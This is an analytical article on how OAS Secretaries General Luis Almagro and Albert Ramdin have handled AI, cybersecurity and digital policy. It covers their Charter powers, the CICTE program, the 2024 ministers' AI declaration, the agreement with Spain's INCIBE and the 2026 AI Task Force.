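# Luis Almagro and Albert Ramdin on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and digital policy at the Organization of American States

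## What an OAS Secretary General can do about digital policy

The Organization of American States (OAS) is the political body of the countries of the Americas. It was founded in Bogotá on 30 April 1948, and its permanent staff, the General Secretariat, works in Washington. In a brochure, the OAS (2013) calls itself the hemisphere's principal political forum. Its four areas of work are democracy, human rights, multidimensional security and integral development. Multidimensional security, which includes cybersecurity, is the OAS term for protection against dangers that armies alone cannot meet, such as terrorism and crime. Integral development covers economic, social, educational, cultural, scientific and technological cooperation.

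A Secretary General can persuade governments, offer technical help and run the OAS's staff, though most of these powers come with a condition. Luis Almagro of Uruguay held the post from May 2015 to May 2025, and Albert Ramdin of Suriname has held it since. Artificial intelligence (AI) reached the organization's agenda during their terms, but neither man could set digital policy for the Americas as a minister can for a country. Article 1 of the *Charter of the Organization of American States* (1997), the founding treaty with its later amendments, limits the organization to powers the treaty expressly grants, none of which allows it to intervene in a country's internal affairs. Governments remain responsible for data protection laws, rules on AI in public offices and national cybersecurity strategies.

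The General Assembly elects the Secretary General for five years (Article 108). It is the highest decision-making body of the OAS, and foreign ministers meet there every year. Each country has one vote, and decisions normally require an absolute majority of all member states (Articles 56 and 59). A Secretary General may be re-elected once, and his successor must come from another country. Almagro served two terms, so by 2025 he could not stand again and no Uruguayan could replace him. Two thirds of the member states can remove a Secretary General before his term ends "whenever the proper functioning of the Organization so demands" (Article 116).

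### Powers he can use without a vote

The Secretary General has the most freedom when he speaks. Under Article 110, he or his representative may speak at any OAS meeting, though without a vote. The same article lets him bring a matter before the General Assembly or the Permanent Council, the body of ambassadors that meets through the year in Washington, if he thinks it might threaten the hemisphere's peace and security or the development of its states. The governments then decide what to do. These matters aren't limited to coups and border disputes. A cyberattack that shut down a ministry would qualify, and a Secretary General who thought AI would leave poorer members further behind could make a case for raising that too.

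Convening is more complicated because states call the formal meetings. The Permanent Council can call a special session of the Assembly with the approval of two thirds of the members (Article 58). The Inter-American Council for Integral Development, in which every member state has a seat at ministerial rank, can call ministers together on a particular sector (Article 96). A Secretary General can invite experts, companies and ambassadors to talk at headquarters, and no article requires a vote for that. The 2023 AI roundtable under Almagro was an informal event of this kind, but states call ministers' meetings like the one in 2024.

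The Secretary General can propose digital policy, mainly through the budget. The General Secretariat prepares the first version of the program-budget, which matches money to activities (Article 112(c)), so his staff set the opening figure for cybersecurity or digital government. But the Councils, where governments sit, present draft treaties to the Assembly (Article 73).

His widest practical power is probably over the staff. Article 113 allows him to set up offices, decide how many people to employ, appoint them and fix their duties and pay, within the Assembly's general standards and budget. Under Article 4 of the OAS General Standards, as the Assembly amended it in June 2019, he needs the Assembly's express approval to create or abolish a secretariat, a department or anything of similar importance. He would need that approval for a "Department of Digital Affairs", but not for a working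 group such as Ramdin's AI Task Force of June 2026. He also appoints the Executive Secretary for Integral Development, the top development official, but the Council for Integral Development must approve his choice (Article 117).

As legal representative of the General Secretariat (Article 109), the Secretary General can sign cooperation agreements with governments, companies and other organizations. Article 112(h) requires the Secretariat to build such relations "in accordance with decisions reached by the General Assembly or the Councils". This is less restrictive than it looks, since a broad decision in favor of better cybersecurity would cover many agreements. Agreements with the inter-American specialized organizations are more restricted because they need the Assembly's authorization (Article 128).

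### What only the member states can decide

The Assembly decides the general policy of the organization (Article 54(a)), and the Secretariat carries out the duties that the Assembly, the foreign ministers' emergency meeting or the Councils give it (Article 107). OAS officials call such a duty a mandate. The Assembly also approves the program-budget and sets each country's contribution, and budget decisions require the votes of two thirds of the members (Articles 54(e) and 55). Ramdin could therefore propose technology spending for the 2027 budget, but only the Assembly could adopt it.

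Treaties require still more of governments, since each must ratify for itself. In *Remarks by the Assistant Secretary General of the Organization of American States*, Ramdin (2009) told a counterterrorism meeting that 23 states had joined the Inter-American Convention against Terrorism, which the members had adopted in 2002, and repeated the Assembly's appeal to the others. Seven years after the convention's adoption, neither he nor anyone else in the Secretariat could do more than appeal, and a treaty on AI or data would involve the same wait for ratifications.

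On paper, the staff is independent. Article 118 forbids the Secretary General to seek or take instructions from any government, and Article 119 commits governments not to try to influence him. But in June 2026, Wilkinson (2026), in *U.S. cancels visa of top Caribbean official at OAS*, asked whether Washington was trying to oust Ramdin or force him to comply. A week later, Wilkinson (2026), in *U.S. and hemispheric body in major row over future of organization*, described an escalating dispute over governance and strategic direction. Ramdin was still in office that November, when he discussed the organization's 2027 agenda with President Luis Abinader, according to *Abinader and OAS Secretary General discuss 2027 agenda and Haiti crisis* (Dominican Today, 2026). A Secretary General in such a dispute has reason to choose his subjects carefully, and technology may be one of the safer ones.

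### From a resolution to a program to a speech

Cybersecurity followed the usual order of events. In 2004 the General Assembly adopted a hemispheric cybersecurity strategy. In the resolution, it asked the Permanent Council to keep discussing the subject and to help coordinate the three bodies working on it. These were the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission, a group of cybercrime experts under the region's justice ministers, and the Inter-American Committee against Terrorism (CICTE), which member states had set up in 1999.

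CICTE is a committee of governments, but it has its own secretariat inside the General Secretariat, as Ramdin (2008) explained in *Remarks by Ambassador Albert Ramdin*. That office turned the strategy into a program. It helps countries write national cybersecurity strategies, trains officials and publishes guides for policymakers, infrastructure operators and the teams that respond to computer attacks. The OAS credits it with 18 national strategies and training for more than 15,000 people. These figures measure output, and a country with a strategy can still have weak defenses.

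Governments later expanded the program. In a 2012 declaration, the OAS members of CICTE noted "with satisfaction" its secretariat's work since 2004. Their 2015 declaration, on critical infrastructure such as power and banking systems, added a technical assistance project to the program, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Protection of Critical Infrastructure from Emerging threats*.

Funding was less certain than approval. In a later declaration, CICTE's members asked the Assembly to have the General Secretariat find staff and money for the committee's work plan, but only "within the resources allocated" in the budget. They also expressed interest in a fund for voluntary contributions to cybersecurity. Donors had long paid part of CICTE's costs. In 2009 Ramdin thanked Canada, the United States and Spain, and announced a contribution from the Bahamas. A Secretary General who wants a larger digital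 program therefore needs a mandate from the Assembly and a good share of the money from donors.

The speech usually comes at the end of this chain. South Florida Caribbean News' *Experts and Authorities in the Region Hold Dialogue on Cyber Security* quotes Ramdin praising the 2004 strategy as "a model of forward thinking and unity" at a cybersecurity dialogue in Washington, which The Bahamas Investor dates to 13 December 2012. He was defending a policy that governments had chosen eight years earlier. In his 2008 remarks on security at tourist sites, he put the Secretariat under the member states' direction, saying it would be at the disposal of their experts if they agreed that more work was needed.

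Two other parts of the OAS matter for digital policy. The Executive Secretariat for Integral Development handles economic, social, science and technology cooperation. Under Article 98, it carries out the projects that the Council for Integral Development approves and reports back to it. The GEALC Network brings together the heads of digital government from across the Americas, who put tax filing, permits and identity documents online. The OAS provides the network's technical secretariat and can help these officials share methods, but each answers to their own government.

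### The two men before they took office

Almagro is a lawyer and career diplomat who was Uruguay's foreign minister from 2010 to 2015, under President José Mujica. At the OAS, he was known for subjects other than technology. Davis, in *Former Suriname Minister Albert Ramdin sworn in as OAS Secretary General*, remembers him for outspoken advocacy on democracy and human rights.

According to the OAS biography, Ramdin had been Suriname's ambassador to the organization and a senior official of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) before he served as Assistant Secretary General of the OAS from 2005 to 2015. The Assistant Secretary General is secretary of the Permanent Council and acts for the Secretary General on any matter the Secretary General delegates (Article 115). Ramdin was Suriname's foreign minister from 2020 until 10 March 2025, when the Assembly elected him Secretary General, the first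 from a CARICOM country.

Sources differ by a few days on when Ramdin's term began. The date to use is 26 May 2025, which the biography gives. PAHO (2025), the Pan American Health Organization, wrote just after the election and expected the term to begin on 25 May. The OAS list of his speeches includes an "assumption of office" address on 30 May, the date of the ceremony.

Ramdin spoke about cybersecurity as deputy, well before he led the organization. The OAS list of his speeches includes one "Delivered at CICTE'S Cyber Security Meeting" in Washington on 31 August 2012, and the fullest accounts of his views come from events in the following two years. On 24 June 2013 he opened a CICTE exercise in which officials practiced responding to a simulated attack on critical infrastructure. In the OAS press release, he said attacks were occurring with "frightening frequency" and did not spare small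 states. The exercise was meant to test how well officials could analyze and contain an attack, and whether countries could communicate with one another during one. The OAS had also begun to include policymakers, because they and the technicians could lose touch in a crisis. Ramdin thanked the United States for making the mobile training laboratory possible.

In October 2014, at a workshop for officials from 28 member states, he linked cybersecurity to elections, saying that cyberattacks had "threatened to derail electoral voting processes in several OAS member states", as quoted in CARICOM's *OAS says cyber vulnerabilities affect wide range of targets in the Caribbean*. This moved cybersecurity from counterterrorism into the OAS's work on democracy, where small states have as much at stake as large ones.

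This does not show a lifelong commitment to cybersecurity, because a deputy's speeches follow the calendar of meetings, as a Secretary General's mostly do. When Ramdin addressed CICTE's annual session in March 2009, nearly five years after the Assembly adopted the strategy, he kept to the session's theme, border control, and did not mention cybersecurity.

### How to read the record

The best evidence of what a Secretary General said is a recording, or a text that the OAS issued after the event. Ramdin's 2009 remarks are a text of this kind, with "Delivered" and the date of the session under the title. Other entries in his list of speeches have "prepared remarks" or "talking points" in the title, so someone wrote them beforehand. The speaker may have cut or improvised passages, so these texts are good evidence of what he and his staff planned to say but weaker evidence of what the audience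 heard. The same caution applies to texts labeled "draft" or "check against delivery".

Press releases are less direct evidence. The quoted words are probably the speaker's own, but a press officer chose them, and the rest is paraphrase. Releases can also contain errors. The one on the December 2012 dialogue at one point calls Ramdin "the Secretary General", a post José Miguel Insulza held at the time. News reports need the same care. Davis reports that Ramdin spoke of AI in his inaugural address, but paraphrases him instead of quoting him.

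Reports with the OAS logo are easy to misattribute to the Secretary General. The opening letter of OAS and Symantec's *Latin American + Caribbean Cyber Security Trends* (2014) is from Adam Blackwell, then the OAS Secretary for Multidimensional Security, not the Secretary General. The credits of *Reporte Ciberseguridad 2020* (2020), a joint study by the OAS and the Inter-American Development Bank, include Almagro, but a notice in the report attributes the opinions to its authors. A foreword Almagro signed can be attributed to him, even if someone else drafted it.

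Officials below the Secretary General speak for their programs, and sometimes only for themselves. Contreras (2015) opened a slide presentation on the OAS's cybersecurity work, *Esfuerzos de la @OEA_Cyber en las Américas*, with a disclaimer that its contents did not necessarily reflect the views of the General Secretariat or the member governments. The OAS keeps separate lists of speeches for the Secretary General, his deputy and other officials. Resolutions and declarations belong to the governments that adopt them, even when the Secretariat's staff drafted much of the text.

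## Almagro, 2015 to 2025: cybersecurity, the 2023 AI roundtable and the 2024 ministers' meeting

The OAS list of Almagro's speeches has 90 entries. Only one title mentions artificial intelligence, for a roundtable in Washington on 4 May 2023. Twelve titles mention Venezuela or its crisis, starting with two letters about the elections of December 2015. Three entries from the last months of 2023 are reports on the transfer of power in Guatemala. No title mentions cybersecurity, although the OAS ran a cybersecurity program throughout his ten years in office.

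Counting titles is a crude method, though. The list is a fair guide to Almagro's priorities, but it doesn't show everything he spoke about. Nicaragua's government began to leave the OAS in November 2021, after the General Assembly declared that the country's elections had no democratic legitimacy. It completed its withdrawal two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2025), a briefing for the U.S. Congress. This was one of the largest disputes of Almagro's time in office, yet none of the 90 titles mentions Nicaragua. The list also has no entries between September 2024 and late May 2025, although Almagro addressed the Dominican Senate in February 2025. And a speech with a general title such as "Inaugural Address" could include several minutes on digital government.

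### Cybersecurity

CICTE's cybersecurity program was already eleven years old when Almagro took office. In 2015 the OAS joined the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a network in which governments, companies and other organizations coordinate training and technical help. It may have decided to join before Almagro's term began, since his predecessor, José Miguel Insulza, was in office for part of that year. In 2018, under Almagro, the OAS set up the forum's hub for Latin America and the Caribbean, according to GFCE's (2024) report on a regional meeting.

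The hub mostly connects countries that need help with those who can provide or pay for it. Donors can otherwise easily offer one country three versions of the same course while its neighbor gets none. An online tool, the Cybil Portal, helps members share knowledge and avoid duplicating one another's projects. This is a sensible role for the OAS, which has contacts in every member government but not much money of its own.

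By 2024 the cybersecurity specialists were also discussing AI. On 9 September, 115 people came to OAS headquarters for the forum's fourth regional meeting. One session covered what governments in the region need to govern AI. Another covered how to fit national AI strategies into national cybersecurity strategies, which CICTE had been helping countries write for years. A tax office that installs an AI system gives attackers another target, but, as several speakers pointed out, AI can also help a response team handle an attack.

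The Executive Secretariat for Integral Development also gave a presentation on emerging technologies, so the program included both security and development staff from the OAS. CICTE's cybersecurity section reported on its global survey of women in cybersecurity, which found that their representation had improved over five years but that harassment and unequal pay persisted. The participants concluded that AI is a public technology and needs solutions that work across sectors and borders.

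GFCE's account does not mention Almagro, and his credit in the 2020 cybersecurity report is evidence of institutional backing, not of a personal argument. The program would probably have been much the same under another Secretary General.

### The roundtable and other speeches on technology

Member states took up AI before Almagro's roundtable. On 25 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Inter-American Council for Integral Development held a meeting on AI and digital transformation. According to an OAS reference list, the meeting focused on public policy and ethics, with the goals of promoting sustainable development and addressing climate change.

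The roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence: Public Policy Imperatives for the Americas", followed six months later. "Imperatives" is a strong word for an OAS event, and it presents AI as something governments must act on, not just a matter for companies and researchers. The OAS lists Almagro's contribution as "Draft Opening Remarks", so his office prepared a text for him to open the meeting. The title is not enough to infer which risks and benefits he named or what he asked of governments, and it would be a mistake to attribute to him the language that ministers adopted 19 months later.

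In December 2024, the science ministers recalled two "multi-sectoral policy dialogues" on AI that the OAS had hosted in 2023. The May roundtable was almost certainly one of them, since its full title includes the phrase "High-Level Roundtable Policy Dialogue". The ministers' declaration, the OAS's *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024), groups these dialogues with a 2023 meeting of the Inter-American Committee on Science and Technology (COMCYT, its Spanish acronym). Together, the events drew officials, technology executives and researchers from 26 member states. In the ministers' view, the events had highlighted an urgent need for countries to cooperate on guidelines for AI, with attention to transparency, accountability and support for workers.

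The same year, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence produced the first Latin American AI index with support from the OAS and two development banks, according to the event program from CEPAL (2023), the UN's economic commission for the region. Member states also launched the Inter-American Framework on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA, its Spanish acronym) that year. *Inter-American Framework and Guidelines on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalog of AI policies, explains that governments had trouble adopting models from elsewhere. A law written for a rich country may depend on a regulator or a budget that a small state does not have. The framework offers guidelines by theme, a regional study and a model policy that each country can adapt. The OAS coordinated the officials, companies and civil society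 groups that developed it through working groups, peer review and public consultation.

Almagro explained his thinking about technology most clearly near the end of his second term, at a seminar on parliaments and prosperity in the Dominican Senate on 5 February 2025. According to DR1's *OAS's Almagro in the Dominican Republic* (2025), he argued that Latin America had suffered a "reverse transfer of resources" by exporting its best talent and knowledge to developed countries. He said the region had to bring in knowledge and build capacity at home, and that countries that failed to bring technology into all their political institutions would fall behind. "We cannot afford to be the region with the fewest patents", he said, probably in Spanish, and he urged governments to support research and international scientific collaboration.

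He then tied this to democracy, his usual subject. He said that countries without stable democracies had ended in humanitarian and migration crises, and that only stronger and more cohesive societies could use emerging technologies to create good jobs. The argument fits Venezuela, which lost much of its professional class as its democracy collapsed, but it fits China poorly, since China files more patents than any democracy. In DR1's account, he treated technology almost entirely as a means of development, and there is no mention of AI or the harms that digital systems can cause. He seems to have asked the legislators for favorable conditions rather than for any particular law.

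Other occasions provide less evidence. In June 2019 Almagro addressed the General Assembly in Medellín under the title "Innovating to Strengthen Multilateralism in the Hemisphere". The title refers to innovation in how governments cooperate, so it is weak evidence that the speech was about technology. The OAS's *Política en la Era Digital*, the program of a public lecture on AI and democracy, names Almagro as one of two people who would open the event before the philosopher Daniel Innerarity spoke. The lecture connected AI to the cause Almagro cared about most, but the program shows only that he was scheduled to speak.

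### From the 2022 summit to the 2024 Declaration

The science ministers' meeting of 12 and 13 December 2024 produced the most important AI document of Almagro's tenure. Governments had spent three years preparing for it. In their 2021 Declaration of Jamaica, the science ministers launched a youth academy intended to teach technology skills to 10,000 young people by 2024, and decided to develop a network of research centers. According to an OAS summary of the program, the first two were a blockchain center in the Mexican state of Hidalgo and a center for robotics and AI at a university in Barranquilla, Colombia. By the end of 2024, the network had seven centers.

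On 9 June 2022, at the Summit of the Americas in Los Angeles, heads of state and government adopted a Regional Agenda for Digital Transformation. They committed to promote transparency and accountability in digital technologies, including the "responsible and ethical development and use of artificial intelligence systems". Each country would act in line with its own laws, and so could decide how much to change. Almagro spoke at the summit the next day.

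The General Assembly took up AI in more detail on 27 June 2024, in Paraguay, and issued mandates to discuss and study it. In a resolution on development, member states decided "to engage in dialogue" on using AI for social and economic ends, and to share good practices for AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy. They also wanted to compare ways of protecting personal data. In a separate resolution on security, they asked the Committee on Hemispheric Security to hold a special meeting on AI in 2025, and the Secretariat for Multidimensional Security to study AI in crime prevention, border security and the fight against organized crime.

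Six months later, more than 150 people came to Washington for the science ministers' meeting. It was the first of these meetings to include people from all four of the organization's areas of work, according to OAS (2024). Rodrigo Goñi, a Uruguayan legislator, argued there for laws that make the limits of AI clear while promoting innovation, according to ParlAmericas (2024), the organization of the hemisphere's legislatures.

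The ministers adopted a Declaration and a Plan of Action. In 12 of the Declaration's 20 operative paragraphs they urge, recommend or encourage action, and in three they thank or acknowledge someone. Their main promise, in the second paragraph, is "to define and implement an Inter-American AI agenda" that fosters innovation, protects human rights and supports development. They also recommend that states help develop model governance frameworks that each country could adapt to its circumstances. The text sets no deadline for the agenda and does not require governments to report progress. The ministers ask states to find money and staff for the work "according to available resources".

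The most concrete result was two new working groups under COMCYT, one on models for governing AI and the other on regional cooperation. Peru became chair of the committee until 2027, with Costa Rica and Honduras as vice-chairs, according to the OAS's *VII Meeting of Ministers and High Authorities of Science and Technology* (2024).

There is a good case for an agreement this loose. Brazil and Saint Lucia cannot run the same kind of AI regulator, and a model law gives a small justice ministry a draft it could not write alone. Governments would also have refused a binding text or spent years ratifying it. But science ministers rarely control data protection, policing or consumer law, where most rules on AI would have to go, and a country could endorse the Declaration and do nothing without breaking its terms. The ministers acknowledged that there was "no coordinated hemispheric effort" to use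 AI responsibly for development, two and a half years after their presidents had made the commitment in Los Angeles.

It is uncertain whether Almagro addressed them. The OAS press release quotes Kim Osborne, the Executive Secretary for Integral Development, and Thomas Hastings, the deputy chief of the U.S. mission, but does not mention him. The list of his speeches has no entry for that month, but the list is incomplete, since it omits his address in the Dominican Republic. The statement on record about the Declaration is from Osborne, who said that it should ensure that regional frameworks "reflect the realities and values of Member States".

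### The American grant

On the first day of the meeting, Osborne's secretariat and the U.S. mission launched a project called "Developing an Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework for the Americas". The U.S. Mission to the OAS (2024) announced a grant of over $1.1 million for it. Edwards (2024) reported in *OAS Unveils New AI Initiative* that the grant would support work on policies and institutions, technical standards, cooperation between sectors, training and good practices. Osborne called a model regulatory framework the "centerpiece". It would follow an OAS tradition of writing model texts that countries can adopt in whole or in part.

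The entire grant was small for the OAS, equal to about 1.5% of the $71.4 million it spent from voluntary contributions in 2024. But the ministers had just asked states to pay for the AI agenda out of whatever they had available, and the grant money already existed, so much of the practical work depended on one government.

That government changed 39 days later. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump paused U.S. foreign assistance for 90 days and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, whose title, like that of the OAS Declaration, included the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy". U.S. agencies told the OAS to suspend 49 projects funded by their voluntary contributions. By January 2026 they had allowed 18 to resume and terminated the other 31, which had $13.1 million left to spend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2026). More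 than 50 people at the organization lost their jobs as a result.

The briefing does not name the AI project, so its fate is unclear. It was the kind of project the pause covered, and if it was among the 49, it probably ended, since nearly two thirds of them did. There is little record of the model regulatory framework either. *AI initiatives from Organization of American States*, a page in the OECD's catalog, lists only the data governance framework of 2023. The "model policy" in that entry is part of the data governance framework, not the regulatory framework that Osborne announced. This is only a hint that the model framework stalled, because the catalog relies on officials to submit entries and will miss some initiatives. Still, officials added the 2023 framework in May 2026, when the American project would have been well into its second year.

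### How much of this was Almagro's work?

A skeptic would say that digital policy mattered very little to Almagro. In his last month in office, the Congressional Research Service wrote that he had "focused primarily on democracy and human rights concerns". He gave speeches about Venezuela again and again, which is good evidence of what he thought mattered. Governments had similar priorities. At the General Assembly of June 2023, seven weeks after the AI roundtable, they adopted resolutions on the human rights crisis in Nicaragua and on security in Haiti (OAS 2023).

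His defenders can reply that an organization's digital work does not depend on its leader's speeches. CICTE's staff ran the cybersecurity hub, Osborne's secretariat organized the ministers' meeting, and member states launched the data governance framework and adopted the Declaration. This is all true, and it is a good defense of the OAS but a weaker one of Almagro, because it credits other people. He can fairly claim that he lent his name to work on AI in 2023, before the Assembly had decided to discuss it, and that he let competent officials do their work.

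A Secretary General more interested in AI could have helped most by raising money for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that member states have repeatedly given the OAS new tasks without enough money to carry them out. AI became another of these tasks. Besides the United States, possible donors included Japan, which gave the organization $8.2 million in 2024, Spain, which gave $4.6 million, and the European Union, which gave $3.8 million. If one of them had shared the cost of the AI framework, a change of US president would have put less of it at risk.

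## Ramdin, since 2025: technology in his program, the agreement with Spain and the AI Task Force

Ramdin took over an organization that had promised an AI agenda but had little money to carry it out. He had not campaigned on technology. A month before the General Assembly elected him, he presented his program to the Permanent Council in *Vision Statement* (Ramdin, 2025) under three headings: how the organization runs, how its members cooperate and settle conflicts, and how it supports long-term development.

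Technology came under the last of these. He favored "the transfer of innovative technologies to build sustainable and productive economies" and warned of stiff worldwide competition for such technologies. Technology transfer means passing equipment and know-how to those who lack them, usually through licenses, joint research or training. Developing countries have asked for it since the 1960s, so the same passage could have appeared in a speech decades earlier.

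He mentioned neither AI nor cybersecurity. The omission of cybersecurity is odd because he knew the subject well and had a part on security, where he named organized crime, illegal flows of capital, human trafficking and smuggling. As deputy he had opened CICTE's exercises, and in April 2015, according to the OAS's *Media Center*, he spoke at the Global Conference on Cyberspace in The Hague, where governments launched the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. Perhaps he left cybersecurity out because he was asking ambassadors for votes and expected them to care more about Haiti, migration and the organization's finances.

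### From the inauguration to the 2026 Assembly

AI was part of Ramdin's program by the time he took the oath on 30 May 2025. In his inaugural address he called AI and social media both an opportunity and a threat, according to Caribbean Today's *Suriname's Former Foreign Affairs Minister is Sworn Into Office*. He wanted countries to see the OAS as a partner for digital transformation and the OAS to help them close digital divides, the gaps between people who can get and use digital services and people who can't. He also said that elections must withstand disinformation and cyber threats, a point he had made about cyberattacks in 2014. Davis reports much the same, but shares so many quotations with Caribbean Today that both accounts probably rely on one press release, so Davis adds little confirmation.

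Ramdin's four priorities for his first year were a stronger internal organization, more public visibility, sound finances and Haiti. Technology was not among them. His OAS biography lists digital transformation among the challenges for member states, after climate change and before inequality and migration. Ramdin usually mentions technology as one item in a list like this.

The OAS list of Ramdin's first six speeches, from March to June 2025, has no title about technology. At the General Assembly in Antigua and Barbuda that June, he talked of an "unpredictable and complex world" (quoted in Dutch by Suriname Times) and of pressure on international law and cooperation. He asked the delegates to keep the Americas "a place of peace", according to Caribbean Today's *OAS Opens General Assembly Amidst Growing Financial Problems*. On 4 November he addressed the Latin American Business Council, whose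 members run large companies. The speech's title gives only the name of the event, so it does not show whether he discussed digital investment.

Ramdin mentioned AI at a forum in New York on 24 September 2025. Most of his speech was about nationalism, debt, poverty, organized crime and falling trust in institutions, according to the Global Foundation for Democracy and Development's account, *OAS Secretary General Albert Ramdin Warns of Political and Democratic Challenges* (2025). At the end, he said education would prepare the young people who will lead in the next decade to deal with challenges such as AI, cybersecurity and sustainable development. This is a sensible case for schooling, but it leaves AI to the next generation of leaders, even though OAS science ministers had called cooperation on it urgent nine months earlier.

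Ramdin's clearest omission of AI and cybersecurity came in June 2026, in a newspaper article published on the eve of that year's General Assembly. He mentioned neither in *A vision for the Americas, a renewed commitment to the OAS* (Ramdin, 2026), although the General Secretariat had launched its AI Task Force five days before. He listed what the organization had achieved in a year: 16 election observation missions, the growth of its early warning system for synthetic drugs from four active countries to 18, and renewed support for national identity cards in Haiti. All of these depend on data and digital systems, but he didn't present any of them as digital work.

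The article is good evidence of his priorities because he could choose the subjects, though an article of that length has to leave things out, and he wrote it for general readers who might wonder what the OAS is for. In September 2026 he again spoke about politics, telling an audience in San Juan that the Americas suffered from "harmful polarization" among their leaders (translated from ABC Color's *El secretario general de la OEA lamenta "dañina polarización" entre líderes*, 2026).

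### The agreement with Spain

On 20 February 2026, Ramdin signed a memorandum with INCIBE, Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute. He argued that protecting people's digital rights also protects democracy. This was his most developed idea about technology, and it connects two subjects that the OAS usually handles in separate offices.

The reasoning is presumably that citizens now read the news, organize and deal with the state largely online. If someone takes over a journalist's account, leaks the voter roll or shuts down the website that reports election results, people lose the means to speak freely or to trust a count. A government that secures these systems therefore also protects the vote. The argument suits Ramdin, who has long experience of election observation and comes from a small country that could not easily recover from such an attack.

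Security and rights can also conflict. Software that detects intruders on a network can let a government watch its opponents there, and some governments in the Americas would use it that way. Choosing INCIBE as the partner helps because its experience is closer to consumer protection than to surveillance. It is a civilian agency that advises citizens and businesses and runs a public helpline, while a center under Spain's intelligence service protects the government's own systems.

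The two organizations had already worked together, running a summer training camp from 2016 in the Spanish city of León for police, prosecutors and computer emergency staff. The memorandum therefore gave political backing to an existing relationship, which is useful when budgets are tight, but it did not create a new program. Memorandums of this kind usually name areas of cooperation and leave money and dates for later, so the courses and exercises that follow are a better measure of the agreement's effect than the signing. Spain was still a partner in October, when Panama's foreign minister thanked it, along with the OAS, Canada, the United States, France, Japan and the European Union, for helping to strengthen cybersecurity, though he did not connect this to the February agreement.

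Several organizations outside the OAS also pressed governments on digital rights. They raised concerns about technology and human rights in a joint paper, which EFF, an American digital rights group, published before the Summit of the Americas planned for December 2025. The four main themes in the summit's concept note were citizen security, food, energy and water. Digital policy was not among them, though governments could have fitted cybersecurity under citizen security.

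### Digital identity, the 2025 report and the Panama forum

Other people led most of the digital work of Ramdin's first 18 months. In October 2025 the GEALC Network of digital government authorities adopted the Antigua Declaration and took up a cross-border digital identity for 12 countries, which would let people use an identity from home to deal with offices abroad. A Uruguayan registering a business in another country, for example, would choose "Uruguay" on that country's website, log in with the Uruguayan system and agree to share a name and number. The Uruguayan system would then confirm the person's identity, so the foreign office would not need to issue a new one or store a password.

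The software is the easier part. Each government has to trust the checks the others make before issuing an identity, and they all need to agree on who pays when a check is wrong. These are decisions for national authorities, but a project like this could matter more to ordinary people than any declaration on AI.

The OAS, the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and a research center at the University of Oxford also worked together on the region's main measurement of cybersecurity, which covers 30 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. They used the Oxford center's maturity model, which grades a country in five areas: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. Grades in each area range from "start-up", where little exists, to "dynamic", where the country adapts quickly to new threats.

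The region had improved in all five areas since 2020, and the gap between the stronger and weaker countries had narrowed, according to GCSCC's *Third OAS–IDB Cybersecurity Report 2025 based on CMM published*. Countries were still short of money and trained people, and their ministries, companies and universities coordinated poorly. These results are encouraging, but the model measures laws, teams and courses, which can all improve while attacks increase. The OAS also has an interest in good marks because it had helped many of these governments build what it was now assessing, though Oxford's part in the study reduces this problem.

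Ramdin can take little credit for the progress, since nearly all of the five years came before he took office. The credits of the IDB and OAS's *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2026) list him as Secretary General and Guillermo Moncayo, who worked on the report, as the OAS's project coordinator.

Moncayo, the executive secretary of CICTE, also spoke for the organization when its Cyber Americas Forum opened in Panama City on 28 October 2026. He said that the shared challenge with AI's effect on cybersecurity was to use the opportunities and prepare to manage the risks, according to the Panamanian foreign ministry's account, *La ciberseguridad es un asunto de seguridad nacional, estabilidad económica y soberanía* (2026). This uncontroversial position is close to what Ramdin had said at his inauguration.

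Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, said that AI and automation increase the speed, scale and sophistication of threats, and that states as well as criminals could use cyberattacks for spying, sabotage and economic pressure. He wanted governments to get better at establishing who carried out an attack, known as attribution, and to hold attackers responsible under international law. Panama has a practical interest in this because trade through its canal and ports depends on digital systems, and an attack on them would hurt many other countries.

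The United States sent Sarah Rogers, its under secretary of state for public diplomacy. She defended using technological tools against online manipulation campaigns and distinguished this from censorship. That distinction is difficult for the OAS to make. Ramdin has said that elections must withstand disinformation, but governments disagree about what is disinformation and what is free speech, and the United States pays a large share of the organization's budget.

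At the end of the forum, Panama's public security minister, Frank Alexis Ábrego, called for a permanent regional alliance on cybersecurity and said that AI required more than sporadic cooperation, according to Panamá América's *Panamá lidera iniciativa regional para crear un frente común contra el cibercrimen* (2026). CICTE has run a permanent cybersecurity program for 22 years, so Ábrego was either being unfair to it or asking for something stronger. An alliance could add something if its members promised to warn each other of an attack within hours and to send help, but without such duties it would be just another forum.

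The foreign ministry's account names Moncayo as the OAS speaker and doesn't mention Ramdin, so nothing said at the opening should be attributed to him. *Panamá será sede en diciembre de Conferencia sobre Crimen Organizado Transnacional* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that another of Ramdin's senior officials, Iván Marques, the Secretary for Multidimensional Security, met a Panamanian vice minister in the city the next day to prepare a December conference on organized crime. Leaving cybersecurity to specialists is reasonable, but governments will need to advance the proposal for an alliance unless Ramdin takes it up himself.

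### The AI Task Force

Ramdin has the most direct control over the OAS's own offices. On 16 June 2026 the General Secretariat launched an AI Task Force to coordinate how its staff use AI. The first phase covers assessing current use, choosing pilot projects, setting governance and safeguards, and training staff.

The assessment is a good place to start, because employees in most organizations began using chatbots before anyone wrote rules for them. Managers need to know which offices use which tools, and what information they put into them. A pilot then tests one use on a small scale. Obvious candidates are meeting summaries, searches through decades of resolutions, and translation, since the OAS works in English, Spanish, Portuguese and French. For each pilot, the staff should compare the time saved with the time spent correcting the results.

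Safeguards are more important at the OAS than in an ordinary office. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights receives complaints from people who accuse their own governments of abuse. If an employee pasted a complaint into an outside company's chatbot, the name of a witness could leave the organization's control. Election observers also hold sensitive notes, and a mistranslated sentence in one of their reports could start a political dispute. The task force should settle the rules on confidential material before it starts any pilot that uses such material, even if this delays the savings.

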